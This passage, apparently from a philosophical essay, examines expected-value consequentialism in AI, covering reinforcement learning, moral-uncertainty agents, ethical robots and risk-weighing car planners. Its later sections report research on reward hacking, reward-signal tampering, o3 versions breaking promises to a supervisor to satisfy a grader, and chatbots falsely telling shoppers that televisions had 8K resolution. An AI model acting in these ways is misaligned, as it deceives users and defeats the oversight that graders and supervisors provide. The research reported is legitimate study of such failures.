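If every estimate is within 5 of an act's true expected value, the act with the highest estimate is at most 10 worse in expected value than the best act, since its own estimate may be 5 too high and the best act's 5 too low. So in a single choice, small errors in the estimates can't cause a large loss of expected value.

An approximation can come close to the best expected value and still recommend a very different act. Kwisthout and van Rooij point out that an answer close to the best in value may not resemble the best answer, and one that resembles it may not be close in value. Suppose a drug cures with probability 0.926 and kills otherwise. On the usual figures its expected value is 38.9, so a program with a margin of error of 2 might recommend it over the partial cure, which is worth 40, even though the drug kills 74 patients in every thousand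 and the partial cure kills none.

Most people would call that a grave mistake, but it comes mainly from counting death as only −100. At that value, any risk of death below one in fifteen counts as acceptable even in an exact calculation. A more serious danger is that the estimates fall outside the stated margin because the draws didn't include a rare disaster or the simulator left it out.

Small losses can also add up over a series of choices. Kearns and colleagues show that if a program loses the same amount of expected value at each step, and each step counts for a tenth less than the one before, the total loss can be ten times the loss at a single step.

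Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose judging the program instead of each choice. They object that perfect rationality imposes "fundamentally unsatisfiable requirements" on AI systems. Roughly, a program is "bounded-optimal" if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the situations it faces. A hospital program with one minute to choose could be bounded-optimal even if it misses the best plan for a particular patient, provided that any program that found that plan would do worse for patients overall.

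This gives the hospital a standard that some program can meet, though it doesn't tell the patient whether her own treatment was right. The hospital may be unable to find that program. Sanmay Das, who thinks bounded optimality is the right goal, points out that it depends on which problems we expect the machine to face, and it isn't obvious how to decide that. Even when we know which problems to expect, designing the best program is typically intractable. The designers must then settle for an approximation too, but they have months instead of a minute, and they can test the program on thousands of past cases.

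*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) applies a similar idea to ethics. It defines "moral regret" as the expected loss from using a limited method instead of an ideal one that considers everyone and follows all the consequences. A limited agent has to choose between breadth, which is how many people and interactions it represents separately, and depth, which is how far ahead it looks. A hospital program might predict outcomes for one patient over ten years or for a thousand patients over a week, so two programs with the same values could recommend different treatments.

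The ideal in this definition has full information about the world, so it ranks acts by their actual consequences, as Moore did, except that it gives less weight to later consequences. A program can't calculate its own regret exactly without knowing what the ideal would choose. But designers can compare two programs without knowing this, by running both on the same simulated patients and seeing which does better.

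## Does reinforcement learning put expectable consequentialism into practice?

Designers can improve a hospital program by running several versions on the same simulated patients and keeping the one that does best. Reinforcement learning automates this kind of improvement. A program tries various acts, receives a score for what happens, and gradually changes its behaviour to score higher. Engineers have used this method to build programs that play Go better than any human, and they now use it to help train the language models behind chatbots. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the method's goal as an instance of the "maximum expected utility" principle, which seems very similar to the standard Jackson set for the doctor.

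### Rewards and returns

The theory uses six basic terms:

- A state is the situation the program faces, such as a patient's present condition.
- An action is something the program can do in that state, such as giving a certain drug.
- A reward is the number the program receives after an action.
- A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state.
- The return is the total reward over a whole series of steps, called an episode.
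- The expected return of a policy is the average of the returns it might produce, weighted by their probabilities.

Later rewards usually count for less, with their weight multiplied by a fixed factor γ (gamma) for each step of delay. Murphy interprets this discounting as a probability of 1 − γ that the episode will end at the next step.

Suppose the reward at each step is the moral value of what happens at that step, value adds up over time, and nothing is discounted. The return is then the actual value of everything that follows, and the expected return is its expected value. A program that maximizes expected return therefore has exactly the aim that expectable consequentialism sets.

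The theory mainly evaluates policies, but it can also evaluate a single act by the return expected if the program does that act now and follows a given policy afterwards. The result depends on which policy we assume. Professor Procrastinate would never write the book review if he accepted the invitation, so accepting has a low expected return under the policy he will actually follow, though it has a high one under the best policy he could follow. Jackson and Pargetter's verdict that he ought to decline matches the calculation under his actual policy.

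The highest expected return available from a state s, written V*(s), satisfies Bellman's equation:

V*(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V*(s′)]

R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state will be s′. Suppose a cream irritates the skin today (−5). Tomorrow the patient will be in either a good condition, from which the best expected return is 50, or a bad one, from which it is 0. If the probability of the good condition is 0.8 and γ is 0.9, the expected return from using the cream is −5 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 0) = 31. The program doesn't have to trace every possible future, because the 50 already summarizes what follows from the good condition.

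### Averages instead of sums

A program that has the probabilities can use this equation directly, but a learner usually doesn't have them. One common method, temporal-difference learning, works without them. Suppose the program's first estimate of the cream's value is 20.

1. It applies the cream, records the −5 and finds the patient in the good condition, which it already estimates at 50.
2. This trial suggests that the cream is worth −5 + 0.9 × 50 = 40.
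3. The program moves its estimate a tenth of the way from 20 to 40, which makes it 22.

When a patient ends up in the bad condition, the trial gives a value of −5, and the estimate falls. Good results raise the estimate four times as often as bad results lower it, so after many trials it hovers around 31. The program has approximated the expected value without multiplying any outcome by its probability. A simpler method averages the returns of complete episodes. *RL monte carlo methods*, a textbook chapter, explains that the typical error of this average falls with the square root of the number of episodes.

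This removes most of Feldman's nine steps, because nobody has to list a treatment's possible outcomes, work out their probabilities or add up the products. But the program has to try the treatments instead. When a gamble is as likely to kill as to cure, each result differs from the average by 75, so it takes 225 trials to reduce the typical error in the estimated average to 5, and about 112 patients would die in them.

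The program can practise on simulated patients, but the simulator will be accurate only if its builders know how likely the drugs are to cure or kill. This is much less of a problem in Go, where the rules determine the result of every move.

The program also has to try treatments that look bad. If it always repeated whatever had worked best so far, it might start with the partial cure and never discover a better drug. Murphy describes a simple remedy of choosing an action at random some of the time. If the program does this for one patient in ten, with four treatments to choose from, it will give one of the gambles to 5 per cent of its patients and kill 2.5 per cent of all its patients, even after it has learned that the partial cure is best. Its designers can make it explore less as it learns, but it can't learn about an untried drug unless someone takes it.

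### Chances in training

The probabilities in the standard definition of expected return are chances, because they describe how likely each result really is in the environment, whatever the program has observed. This seems to align reinforcement learning with Oddie and Menzies, who held that the ideal is to maximize chance-weighted value. But the doctor's case shows that a learner can end up acting as a prospectivist would recommend.

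Let each episode be one patient. The program can give the partial cure, the drug in the left bottle, the drug in the right bottle or nothing, and it can't see what the bottles contain. The table shows the average rewards for different ways of setting up the training:

| Where the cure is in training | Left bottle | Right bottle | Partial cure | What the program learns to give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
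| left or right at random | −25 | −25 | 40 | partial cure |
| left in 90% of episodes | 35 | −85 | 40 | partial cure |
| left in 95% of episodes | 42.5 | −92.5 | 40 | left bottle |
| always left | 50 | −100 | 40 | left bottle |

In every episode, one of the bottles contains the cure, and an objectivist would say the program ought to give that drug each time. But when the cure moves at random, the program needs one policy for patients it can't tell apart, and the partial cure does best on average. Hidden differences between episodes thus favor the partial cure, as the doctor's ignorance did in the original case. Murphy describes a more general version, in which hidden features of the environment vary between episodes, as when a video game generates new levels. Some researchers call these "epistemic" problems.

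The verdict, however, depends on the training, which may not match the evidence people have later. Suppose the cure was always on the left in training, but the hospital's supplier fills the bottles at random. The program will keep giving the left bottle, which now has an expected value of −25. A doctor who read a notice from the supplier about this would switch to the partial cure. The program can't use the notice unless its designers let it see such notices and trained it on cases where they mattered.

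### The price of a test

We can represent the program's evidence explicitly with a belief state. In the doctor's case, this is the probability that the left bottle contains the cure, which starts at 0.5 and changes as evidence comes in. If we replace the ordinary states in Bellman's equation with belief states, an act can be worth doing because of what it would reveal.

Suppose a test indicates the right drug 90 per cent of the time, but the discomfort and delay it causes reduce the value of the outcome by 3. Giving the indicated drug then has an expected value of 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (−100) = 35. This is less than the partial cure's 40, so the doctor would give the partial cure whatever the result, and the test would only lose 3. If the test is 98 per cent accurate, the indicated drug is worth 47, or 44 after subtracting the 3 for discomfort and delay, so the test is worth having.

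Repeating a weak test can make it reliable enough to act on. Suppose the doctor runs the 90 per cent test twice, the errors are independent, and she gambles only if the results agree. They agree 82 per cent of the time, and when they do, the drug they indicate is almost 99 per cent likely to be the cure.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Partial cure without testing | 40 |
| One test, 90% accurate | 37 |
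| One test, 98% accurate | 44 |
| Two tests, each 90% accurate | 40.7 |

A program that considered only one test at a time would reject the first and miss the benefit of running both. To avoid this, it has to plan ahead, which is hard in general. But the principle is simple, and it explains when a prospectivist has a duty to find out more.

A Bayes-adaptive learner applies this principle to its ignorance of how the world works, using a belief state that covers the different environments it might be in. In an example from *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a racing driver speeds up and brakes a few times to find out how slippery the track is, although this makes the first race slower. According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the best exploration reduces only the uncertainty that matters for future returns. The driver, for example, has no reason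 to investigate details that don't affect the race, such as the colour of the grandstand.

This version of reinforcement learning is the closest to prospectivism, because its probabilities come from the learner's own evidence and the starting probabilities its designers gave it. *VariBAD* (2019) notes that exact planning of this kind is intractable for all but the smallest tasks. It proposes training a policy that takes an approximate belief as one of its inputs.

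Maximizing expected value can have disturbing results when learning involves experimenting on people. Suppose a doctor has a series of patients with John's complaint. The same drug will completely cure all of them, but she has no test to identify it. She can give everyone the partial cure, which is worth 40 each, or she can try one of the risky drugs on the first patient and use the result to cure every later patient completely. The experiment lowers the expected value for the first patient by 65 and raises it for each later patient by 10. With eight patients, the expected total is 325 with the experiment and 320 without it. A doctor who maximizes expected value should therefore take an even chance of killing her first patient to completely cure the other seven of a skin complaint.

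Few people would accept that, and part of the problem is again that death counts as only −100. At −10,000, the experiment would raise expected value only with 503 or more patients. But a larger penalty doesn't remove the problem, which comes from adding up benefits to different people. The learner does what expected value requires, including the parts that critics of consequentialism have always disliked.

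### Learning what is good

So far the doctor has been uncertain only about facts. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) treats uncertainty about values the same way. In its model, the correct ethical utility function is part of the hidden state, and the agent can learn about it by asking people or watching what they do. This resembles Zimmerman's view of evidence about value.

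They illustrate the model with a problem from Stuart Armstrong called Cake or Death. An agent thinks there is a 50% chance that baking cakes is ethical and a 50% chance that killing people is. Baking someone a cake is worth 1 if baking is ethical, killing three people is worth 3 if killing is ethical, and the wrong choice is worth 0. Baking therefore has an expected value of 0.5, and killing has an expected value of 1.5. If the agent can first ask a reliable companion without losing any value, the expected value rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it should ask.

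Armstrong worried that some agents would avoid asking, because they could foresee that the answer would change their goal. Abel and colleagues prevent this by having their agent always aim at the true utility function, so that an answer changes only its estimate of what that function is. But an agent that couldn't ask would have to kill, because it starts by giving a monstrous view even odds and careful calculation can't correct for that.

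In their other example, a robot must fetch an object from a burning room. The quick route may destroy the robot, the object may burn if the robot takes the long route, and the robot doesn't know which its owner values more. It can ask her, for a penalty of 0.5. Abel and colleagues value the long route at 5.7, and the quick one at 6.5 if the owner cares more about the object and −11 if she cares more about the robot. They conclude that the robot should ask. But at even odds, asking is worth (6.5 + 5.7)/2 − 0.5 = 5.6, slightly less than taking the long route without asking. Their figure of 5.7 seems to leave out the penalty of 10 if the object burns, which happens one time in 20 on the long route. With that penalty included, the long route is worth 5.2 and asking is worth 5.35, so asking is better.

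Abel and colleagues add that their agent wouldn't perform horrible medical experiments to find out whether they are wrong, since it avoids very harmful ways of learning. That is true if the agent already assigns a high probability to the experiments being very bad. The example of the eight patients shows how easily the calculation can favor experimenting instead.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) divides an agent's credence between moral theories, each of which supplies its own "choice-worthiness" function in place of a reward. In one example, a runaway trolley is heading for ten people. The agent can push a large man in front of it, switch it to a track where it will hit two people, or do nothing. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes and treats pushing as especially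 bad.

| | Utilitarian value | Deontological value | Average at even credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −2.5 |
| Switch the track | −2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −5 |

Switching has the highest average, but neither theory ranks it first, so if one of them is true, the agent can be certain that switching isn't the best act. This makes it a Jackson case about morality, in which switching corresponds to the partial cure.

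The average makes sense only if the two theories measure value on the same scale. If we multiplied the utilitarian numbers by a thousand, pushing would have the highest average. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore also tried voting systems. In one, each theory had a limited number of votes to distribute freely, and the agent did whatever the theory with more credence ranked highest, so it almost never switched the track. In another, they rescaled the theories' values so that both varied by the same typical amount, and the agent did compromise. But in a different trolley problem, adding a "doomsday" option that both theories rejected could change which of the other acts the agent chose.

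This work also shows that maximizing expected return isn't in itself consequentialist. A designer can penalize the act of pushing someone, whatever happens afterwards, and the program will learn not to push people. Whether the program follows a consequentialist theory depends on what the designer rewards.

### Lucky episodes and cautious learners

The reward in a single episode depends on what actually happens. If a gamble cures the patient, the program receives 50, more than the partial cure would have earned. The feedback therefore follows Moore's standard, but the target is the expected value that Jackson's standard uses, which the program estimates by averaging rewards over many episodes.

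Some methods leave out the averaging. The Decision Transformer, for instance, is trained on records of past episodes to predict which actions went with which returns. A user then specifies a high return, and the program takes the actions that preceded high returns in the records. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a task in which this fails even with infinite data. One action always earns a reward of 1, while two others are gambles whose random rewards average less than 1. The doctor's case has the same structure. Only the gambles ever earned 50, so a program trained on her records and asked for 50 would gamble. More records wouldn't help, because every 50 in them would still come from a lucky gamble.

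Other methods use averages without aiming for the highest one. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the probability of each possible return. Murphy explains that the program then usually chooses by the average anyway, but it could use the extra information to be more cautious. For example, it could judge a drug by the average of its worst tenth of results. If the drug cures 95 per cent of patients and kills the rest, half of that worst tenth are deaths and half are cures, so the average is −25. The program would choose the partial cure, as it would under Buchak's cautious rule.

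### Reward without value

The comparison with consequentialism depends on the assumption that rewards measure moral value. In practice, a designer writes a scoring rule or trains another program to give scores, and either may be wrong. If a hospital rewarded its program for short stays, the program might discharge patients who were still sick, an example of what researchers call reward hacking.

Nick Bostrom argued that a sufficiently intelligent agent would tamper with its own reward signal. Abel and colleagues reply that his argument applies only to agents that try to maximize the rewards they observe. An agent with access to its reward function can use it to evaluate possible futures, including those in which somebody has altered the signal, and will assign no value to the alteration.

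Language models don't fit that description well, because they learn from the verdicts of a grader, an automated process that scores their answers. A model might learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards, and its behaviour doesn't show which as long as the two coincide. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to distinguish them. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

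| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader would reward. The tendency to side with the grader also grew during training across a set of coding tests, though more on some than on others. Højmark and colleagues expect this to get worse as companies use more reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader rewards earns high scores on almost any task.

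A model like this may be very good at maximizing expected reward. In the hospital it would resemble a doctor who prescribes whatever will look best on the patient's chart. When the chart is accurate, she does what a good consequentialist would do, but her aim gives her no reason to care about the patient when the chart is wrong.

### Feedback before and after the consequences

Many companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people usually give these ratings before they have acted on the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, say such a rating reflects "foresight value", the value a person expects given what she believes after the conversation. The chatbot can raise this value by giving better advice, but also by making her too optimistic.

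They tested this with a shopping assistant. A customer who wants, say, a television with 8K resolution has to rely on the chatbot for information about the products. Another language model played the customers during training. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose while the true usefulness of the purchases fell. In one example, the chatbot said two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

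Liang and colleagues instead simulate what happens after the purchase and show it to the evaluator before she rates the chatbot. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. They then had 200 people use chatbots trained in each way. Ratings ran from 1 to 5. Usefulness was scored as −1 for a product that didn't meet the customer's needs, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

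| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True usefulness | Regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| feedback after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Customers liked both chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. This is a practical reason not to base the probabilities on someone's beliefs when the program can change those beliefs. A chatbot that persuaded John that both gambles were safe would raise the expected value of taking one, as calculated from his beliefs, without making him better off.

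Feedback given after the outcome has its own weakness, though it wouldn't matter much in a shop. Liang and colleagues' simulated evaluators compared two interactions and chose the better one. Suppose an evaluator compares treatments this way, seeing one simulated outcome of each. A gamble with a 0.9 probability of a complete cure beats the partial cure in nine comparisons out of ten. A program that learns only which treatment wins more often will therefore recommend the gamble, following the rule "do what is most likely to be best", which Parfit rejected. A five-point scale would help only a little. If a complete cure gets 5, a partial cure 4 and death 1, a gamble gets a higher average rating than the partial cure whenever it kills fewer than one patient in four. The evaluator would do better to compare many simulated outcomes of each treatment, as in Smart's picture of expected value.

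## What have machines built to weigh expected consequences done so far?

A program that learns from rewards can come close to maximizing expected value without anyone listing outcomes or probabilities. Other machines calculate with explicit numbers, so we can check where those numbers came from and what the designers left out to keep the calculation manageable.

### Two early systems

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called Jeremy that does a simple version of Bentham's moral arithmetic. The user enters each possible act and the people it would affect. For each person, the user chooses one of five levels of pleasure, from very displeasurable (−2) to very pleasurable (2), and one of three likelihoods, which count as 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products for each act and recommends the act with the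 highest total. A fuller calculation would also multiply by how long each pleasure lasts, which this version leaves out.

Suppose the doctor consults Jeremy about John. She enters the partial cure as somewhat pleasurable and very likely, which scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. Each gamble could cure John or kill him, but she can enter only one level of pleasure and one likelihood for it. If she enters the cure, the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and Jeremy recommends the gamble. She can instead enter John as two people, one cured and one dead. The gamble then scores 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, and Jeremy recommends the partial cure. But Jeremy still scores death as no worse than any other very unpleasant result, and treats a one-in-50,000 risk as one in five.

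Anderson and colleagues conclude that machines can follow act utilitarianism at least as well as people, given the same data. That is plausible for the arithmetic, but the user has to do the first four of Feldman's nine steps, the ones Feldman thought hopeless. Anderson and colleagues rejected utilitarianism because it can permit violating people's rights. Their next program, MedEthEx, learned from ethicists' verdicts how to balance several duties when a patient refuses treatment.

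A robot can work out some consequences for itself by simulating them. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, put a small wheeled robot in an arena with a virtual hole and a second robot that couldn't detect the hole and stood in for a person. Every half-second, a simulator on a nearby laptop tried out about 30 possible moves and followed each one ten seconds into the future. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the idea with four moves, rating danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

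| Robot's move | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

Moving ahead and right causes a minor collision that stops the person from reaching the hole. That move also has the lowest total danger, but the robot's rule doesn't use totals. If every move is equally safe for the person, the robot protects itself. Otherwise it makes the move least dangerous for the person, even if that would destroy the robot and reduce the person's danger only from 10 to 9.

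The rule doesn't use explicit probabilities either. The simulator predicts one result for each move, and the robot treats that prediction as certain. It therefore ranks moves by the value of their predicted results, which may differ from both their actual and their expected value. A hospital program that worked this way would prescribe a risky treatment whenever it predicted a cure, however doubtful the prediction was.

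The robot reliably avoided the hole, and when one other robot was in danger, it rescued that robot in every run. When two were heading for the hole from the same distance, it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of 33 runs and both in 9 per cent. In the failed runs, the simulator rated neither rescue above the other, so the robot attempted both without completing either. Successes depended on small accidental differences in where and when the robots started.

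Either rescue would have been much better than none, so a utilitarian could have picked one. But the robot chose again every half-second, and nothing committed it to finishing a rescue it had begun. It needed to compare whole courses of action instead of single moves.

Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, calls the robots' ethics "simple consequentialist ethics". In one experiment, two robots with simulators approached each other. In one run out of five, each predicted that the other would go straight on, and they turned into each other's path before finding a way past. Regan's problem of how agents should allow for each other's choices also arises in this case, because each robot's prediction left out the other's ability to predict.

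Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* gives a practical reason for building robots like these: a simulator can estimate consequences, while it is much harder to see how to build in duties or virtues. But the difficulty depends on the duties. Lindner and colleagues found that a machine can check a plan against a list of forbidden acts very quickly.

### A car that distributes risk

Self-driving cars have to work with probabilities, because a car that was allowed no risk of a collision would never move. The planner described in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each would pose to every road user. This risk is an expected value, because it is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm the collision would cause.

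The probabilities come from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go, with a spread around the most likely path. A statistical model based on American crash records estimates the harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the weight and speed of those involved and the angle and place of impact. The model leaves out age, gender and damage to property, and it does not address whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

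Several simplifications make the calculation fast enough to use while driving. The planner allows for uncertainty about what other road users will do, but not for errors in the car's own sensors or steering. For each road user, it also counts only the riskiest moment on a path, because the risks at successive moments aren't independent and would be hard to combine.

Expected harm is only part of what the planner minimizes. It also tries to distribute risk equally, to limit the greatest possible harm however unlikely that is, and to give less weight to risks that people have brought on themselves. Speed and comfort count too, but only while the car has a path that is safe enough. The following invented example shows how these aims can conflict when a car overtakes a cyclist:

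| Path | Person at risk | Probability of a collision | Harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | cyclist | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Pass wide, near oncoming traffic | car's passenger | 0.0008 | 0.9 | 0.00072 |

Passing wide has the lower expected harm and leaves a smaller gap between the two people's risks, but the worst possible outcome is less bad if the car passes close. The planner doesn't multiply this worst-case harm by its tiny probability, so that harm could easily outweigh everything else. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore shrink the worst-case harm, which is less than 1, by raising it to a power. With equal weights, and leaving aside responsibility, speed and comfort, that power must be at least 74 for the planner to choose to pass wide here. The influence of expected harm on the car's choice thus depends heavily on a technical setting. Geisslinger and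 colleagues think society should decide the weights and how much risk is acceptable.

They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios against a selfish one that minimized only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They gave the aims equal weight but left out responsibility, because the simulated traffic didn't react to the car. In the 100 highest risks for each group, their planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but exposed others to much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

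The results were less clear for the accidents that actually happened in the simulations, where other road users suffered about as much total harm with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the difference between risk and harm to inaccuracies in their risk model and to the small number of accidents.

With so few accidents, chance could easily produce such a difference. Suppose one planner has a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident in each scenario and another has half that chance. In 2,000 scenarios we would expect two accidents from the first and one from the second, but about 39 per cent of the time the more dangerous planner would have no more accidents than the safer one. The result therefore neither refutes nor confirms the risk estimates. Testing them would take many more scenarios, or importance sampling.

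The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023), where the team works, reported that the researchers had validated the software only in simulations and planned to try it on the road in a research vehicle.

### Counting steps and regrets

Following rules might take less computation than working out consequences each time. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, compared three programs by counting the steps they took. The programs faced ten situations repeatedly, making 300 decisions in all. Each act had a fixed value between −40 and 40, which a program could learn only by trying the act.

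- The first program tried every act, then searched through all the recorded values whenever it had to choose.
- The second repeated the first act it found with a positive value.
- The third worked like the first until it had found the best act, then stored a rule such as "in this situation, do that".

The second program was faster than the first but often chose acts that were good enough rather than best. The third did as well as the first with a twentieth of the resources.

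The third program got its rules by comparing consequences, and it saved time by storing the answers. Any consequentialist can do that if the same situation comes up again. Stenseke and Balkenius didn't run a program that followed rules from another source, so the experiment doesn't show whether deontology takes less computation than consequentialism.

The experiment also left out uncertainty, so one trial was enough to reveal an act's value. If an act were a gamble, one trial might happen to cure the patient, and the third program would then record 50 as the gamble's value and make a rule of prescribing it. Stenseke and Balkenius recommend trying every act only where none has devastating results.

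Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, handle uncertainty with an idea from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. To judge a choice, we imagine looking back on it from each possible outcome. Suppose a company can either develop a beauty product or research a drug that has an even chance of saving lives. If it chooses the beauty product, it may have reason to regret missing the chance to save lives. If it chooses the drug and the research fails, it has nothing to regret, because it knew the risk and was right to accept it.

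In the planner, a complaint against a choice counts only if another choice could have led to something better and had better prospects beforehand. The planner works out how likely each plan is to lead to such complaints and selects the least likely one. In the doctor's case, a partly cured patient can say that one of the other two drugs would have cured him completely. But both of those drugs were gambles, and neither had better prospects beforehand, so his complaint doesn't count.

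Kolker and colleagues developed their method partly because they think maximizing expected utility can have disagreeable results. If utilitarianism is the only theory in use, however, their method selects the same acts as maximizing expected utility. No complaint can succeed against an act with the highest expected value, because nothing had better prospects, while every act with a lower expected value risks a successful complaint. The planner can depart from expected value only when it has to combine several moral theories.

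Their test case concerns Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the simple version, Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each of the two hours before his next delivery, so waiting gives him a 16 per cent chance of survival. If he steals, there is a 30 per cent chance that one of them dies and a 10 per cent chance that both do. If each death counts as −10, waiting has an expected value of −8.4 and stealing has an expected value of −5.

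In the larger version, Hal has to wait 200 minutes and can be caught on the way to Carla's house. The planner had to consider 286 combinations of situation and time. The table shows what the planner recommended when Kolker and colleagues changed whose welfare counted and whether stealing was wrong in itself. The score is roughly the probability of a justified complaint.

| What counts | Recommendation | Score | Time (milliseconds) |
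|---|---|---|---|
| Both people's welfare equally | steal | 0.109 | 52.2 |
| Carla's welfare first, then Hal's | wait | 0 | 53.0 |
| Hal's welfare first, then Carla's | steal | 0 | 66.4 |
| Both equally, and a ban on stealing | steal | 0.237 | 70.2 |

These times are short, but the problem is small. The planner compares the different ways a plan might turn out, and their number can grow exponentially. Kolker and colleagues therefore recommend the planner only for small problems that call for careful ethical scrutiny, and suggest sampling possible histories to make it faster.

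The probabilities are also invented. In the larger version, Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying in every ten minutes without insulin, so his chance of surviving until the delivery is about one in 91 million. The test shows that the planner can apply several theories to numbers it is given, but not that it could obtain them in a real emergency.

### How language models treat lotteries

A language model's choices may follow a pattern that looks like a table of values, even though nobody programmed one into it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then looked for a set of numerical values to explain the choices.

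A ranking gives only the order of outcomes, so Mazeika and colleagues inferred the distances between them from how consistently a model chose one over another. They gave an outcome a much higher value if the model nearly always chose it, and put the two values close together if its answers varied.

They also asked the models about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. If a model's other choices imply that it values one outcome at 10 and another at 0, it should value an even chance of each at 5. Larger models came closer to this standard, including when they had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the value a larger model placed on a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was closer to the average of its values for the individual candidates, weighted by the chances it gave them. In answer to open-ended questions, the largest models named their most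 valued outcome more than 60 per cent of the time.

These models' preferences increasingly resembled those of an agent that maximizes expected utility, but this doesn't make them good consequentialists. The models were maximizing by their own values, some of which were objectionable. GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States. A doctor who cared ten times as much about some patients as others could also maximize expected utility by her own values. The lottery experiments also recorded the models' stated preferences, not what they did when someone's welfare depended on it.

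*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports that language models give unlikely events too much weight when they read a description of the odds, but too little when they have to learn the odds from experience. People do the same. A model with this bias might reject a good drug after reading that it kills one patient in a million, yet recommend a more dangerous one after seeing a few thousand records without a death. Mazeika and colleagues found that models came closer to expected utility as they grew, but not that they matched it exactly, so these errors don't contradict their finding.

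*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) describes a broader test of eight biases in 45 models, based on more than 2.8 million answers. The models' answers were consistent with the biases in 17.8 to 57.3 per cent of situations.

Whether a model weighs consequences can depend on what information it gets. *Street-Level AI* (2025) asked models to compare pairs of households and measured whether they prioritized the more vulnerable household or the one with better predicted outcomes. The models were inconsistent when they had only raw data about the households, but each consistently followed one approach or the other when it had only the predicted outcomes. So a hospital that wanted a model to weigh consequences might have to give it the predictions, and even then the model might still prioritize need.

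### Hindsight and guessing

Someone who judges decisions by the evidence available at the time should give the same verdict on the doctor whether her patient lives or dies. We could test a language model by giving it two versions of the story that differ only in how they end. The story would have to state the odds, because otherwise the ending would be evidence about how dangerous the drug was. Suppose the drug's risk of death was equally likely to be 1 per cent or 50 per cent. If the patient dies, the probability that the risk was 50 per cent rises to about 98 per cent. A model that then blamed the doctor more wouldn't necessarily be biased by the outcome, since the death would be some evidence that she had been reckless.

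*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) suggests one way a story's ending could influence a model's verdict, though it doesn't test this directly. Models blamed narrators more when they condemned themselves or admitted that they had behaved the same way before, and attempts at self-justification tended to backfire. The paper acknowledges that some of this may be reasonable, since an admission can be evidence of a fault. But a doctor whose patient has died is more likely to write "I should never have done it" than one whose patient has recovered, even if both made the same choice on the same evidence. A model that reacts to her self-condemnation could therefore blame her more because of bad luck.

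Judging a decision by the evidence also requires probabilities that fit the evidence, and an overconfident machine will get these wrong. The AA-Omniscience test, from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In the table, the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), and the other three come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

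| Model | Guesses, as a share of questions it couldn't answer correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

A high rate doesn't prove that a model misjudges its own knowledge. Suppose a right answer gains a point, a wrong one loses a point and "I don't know" scores nothing. A model that is 60 per cent sure of each answer, and right 60 per cent of the time, should answer every question. All its failures will then be wrong answers rather than "I don't know", even though its confidence is accurate. A model that always says "I don't know" will have a rate of zero but will be useless.

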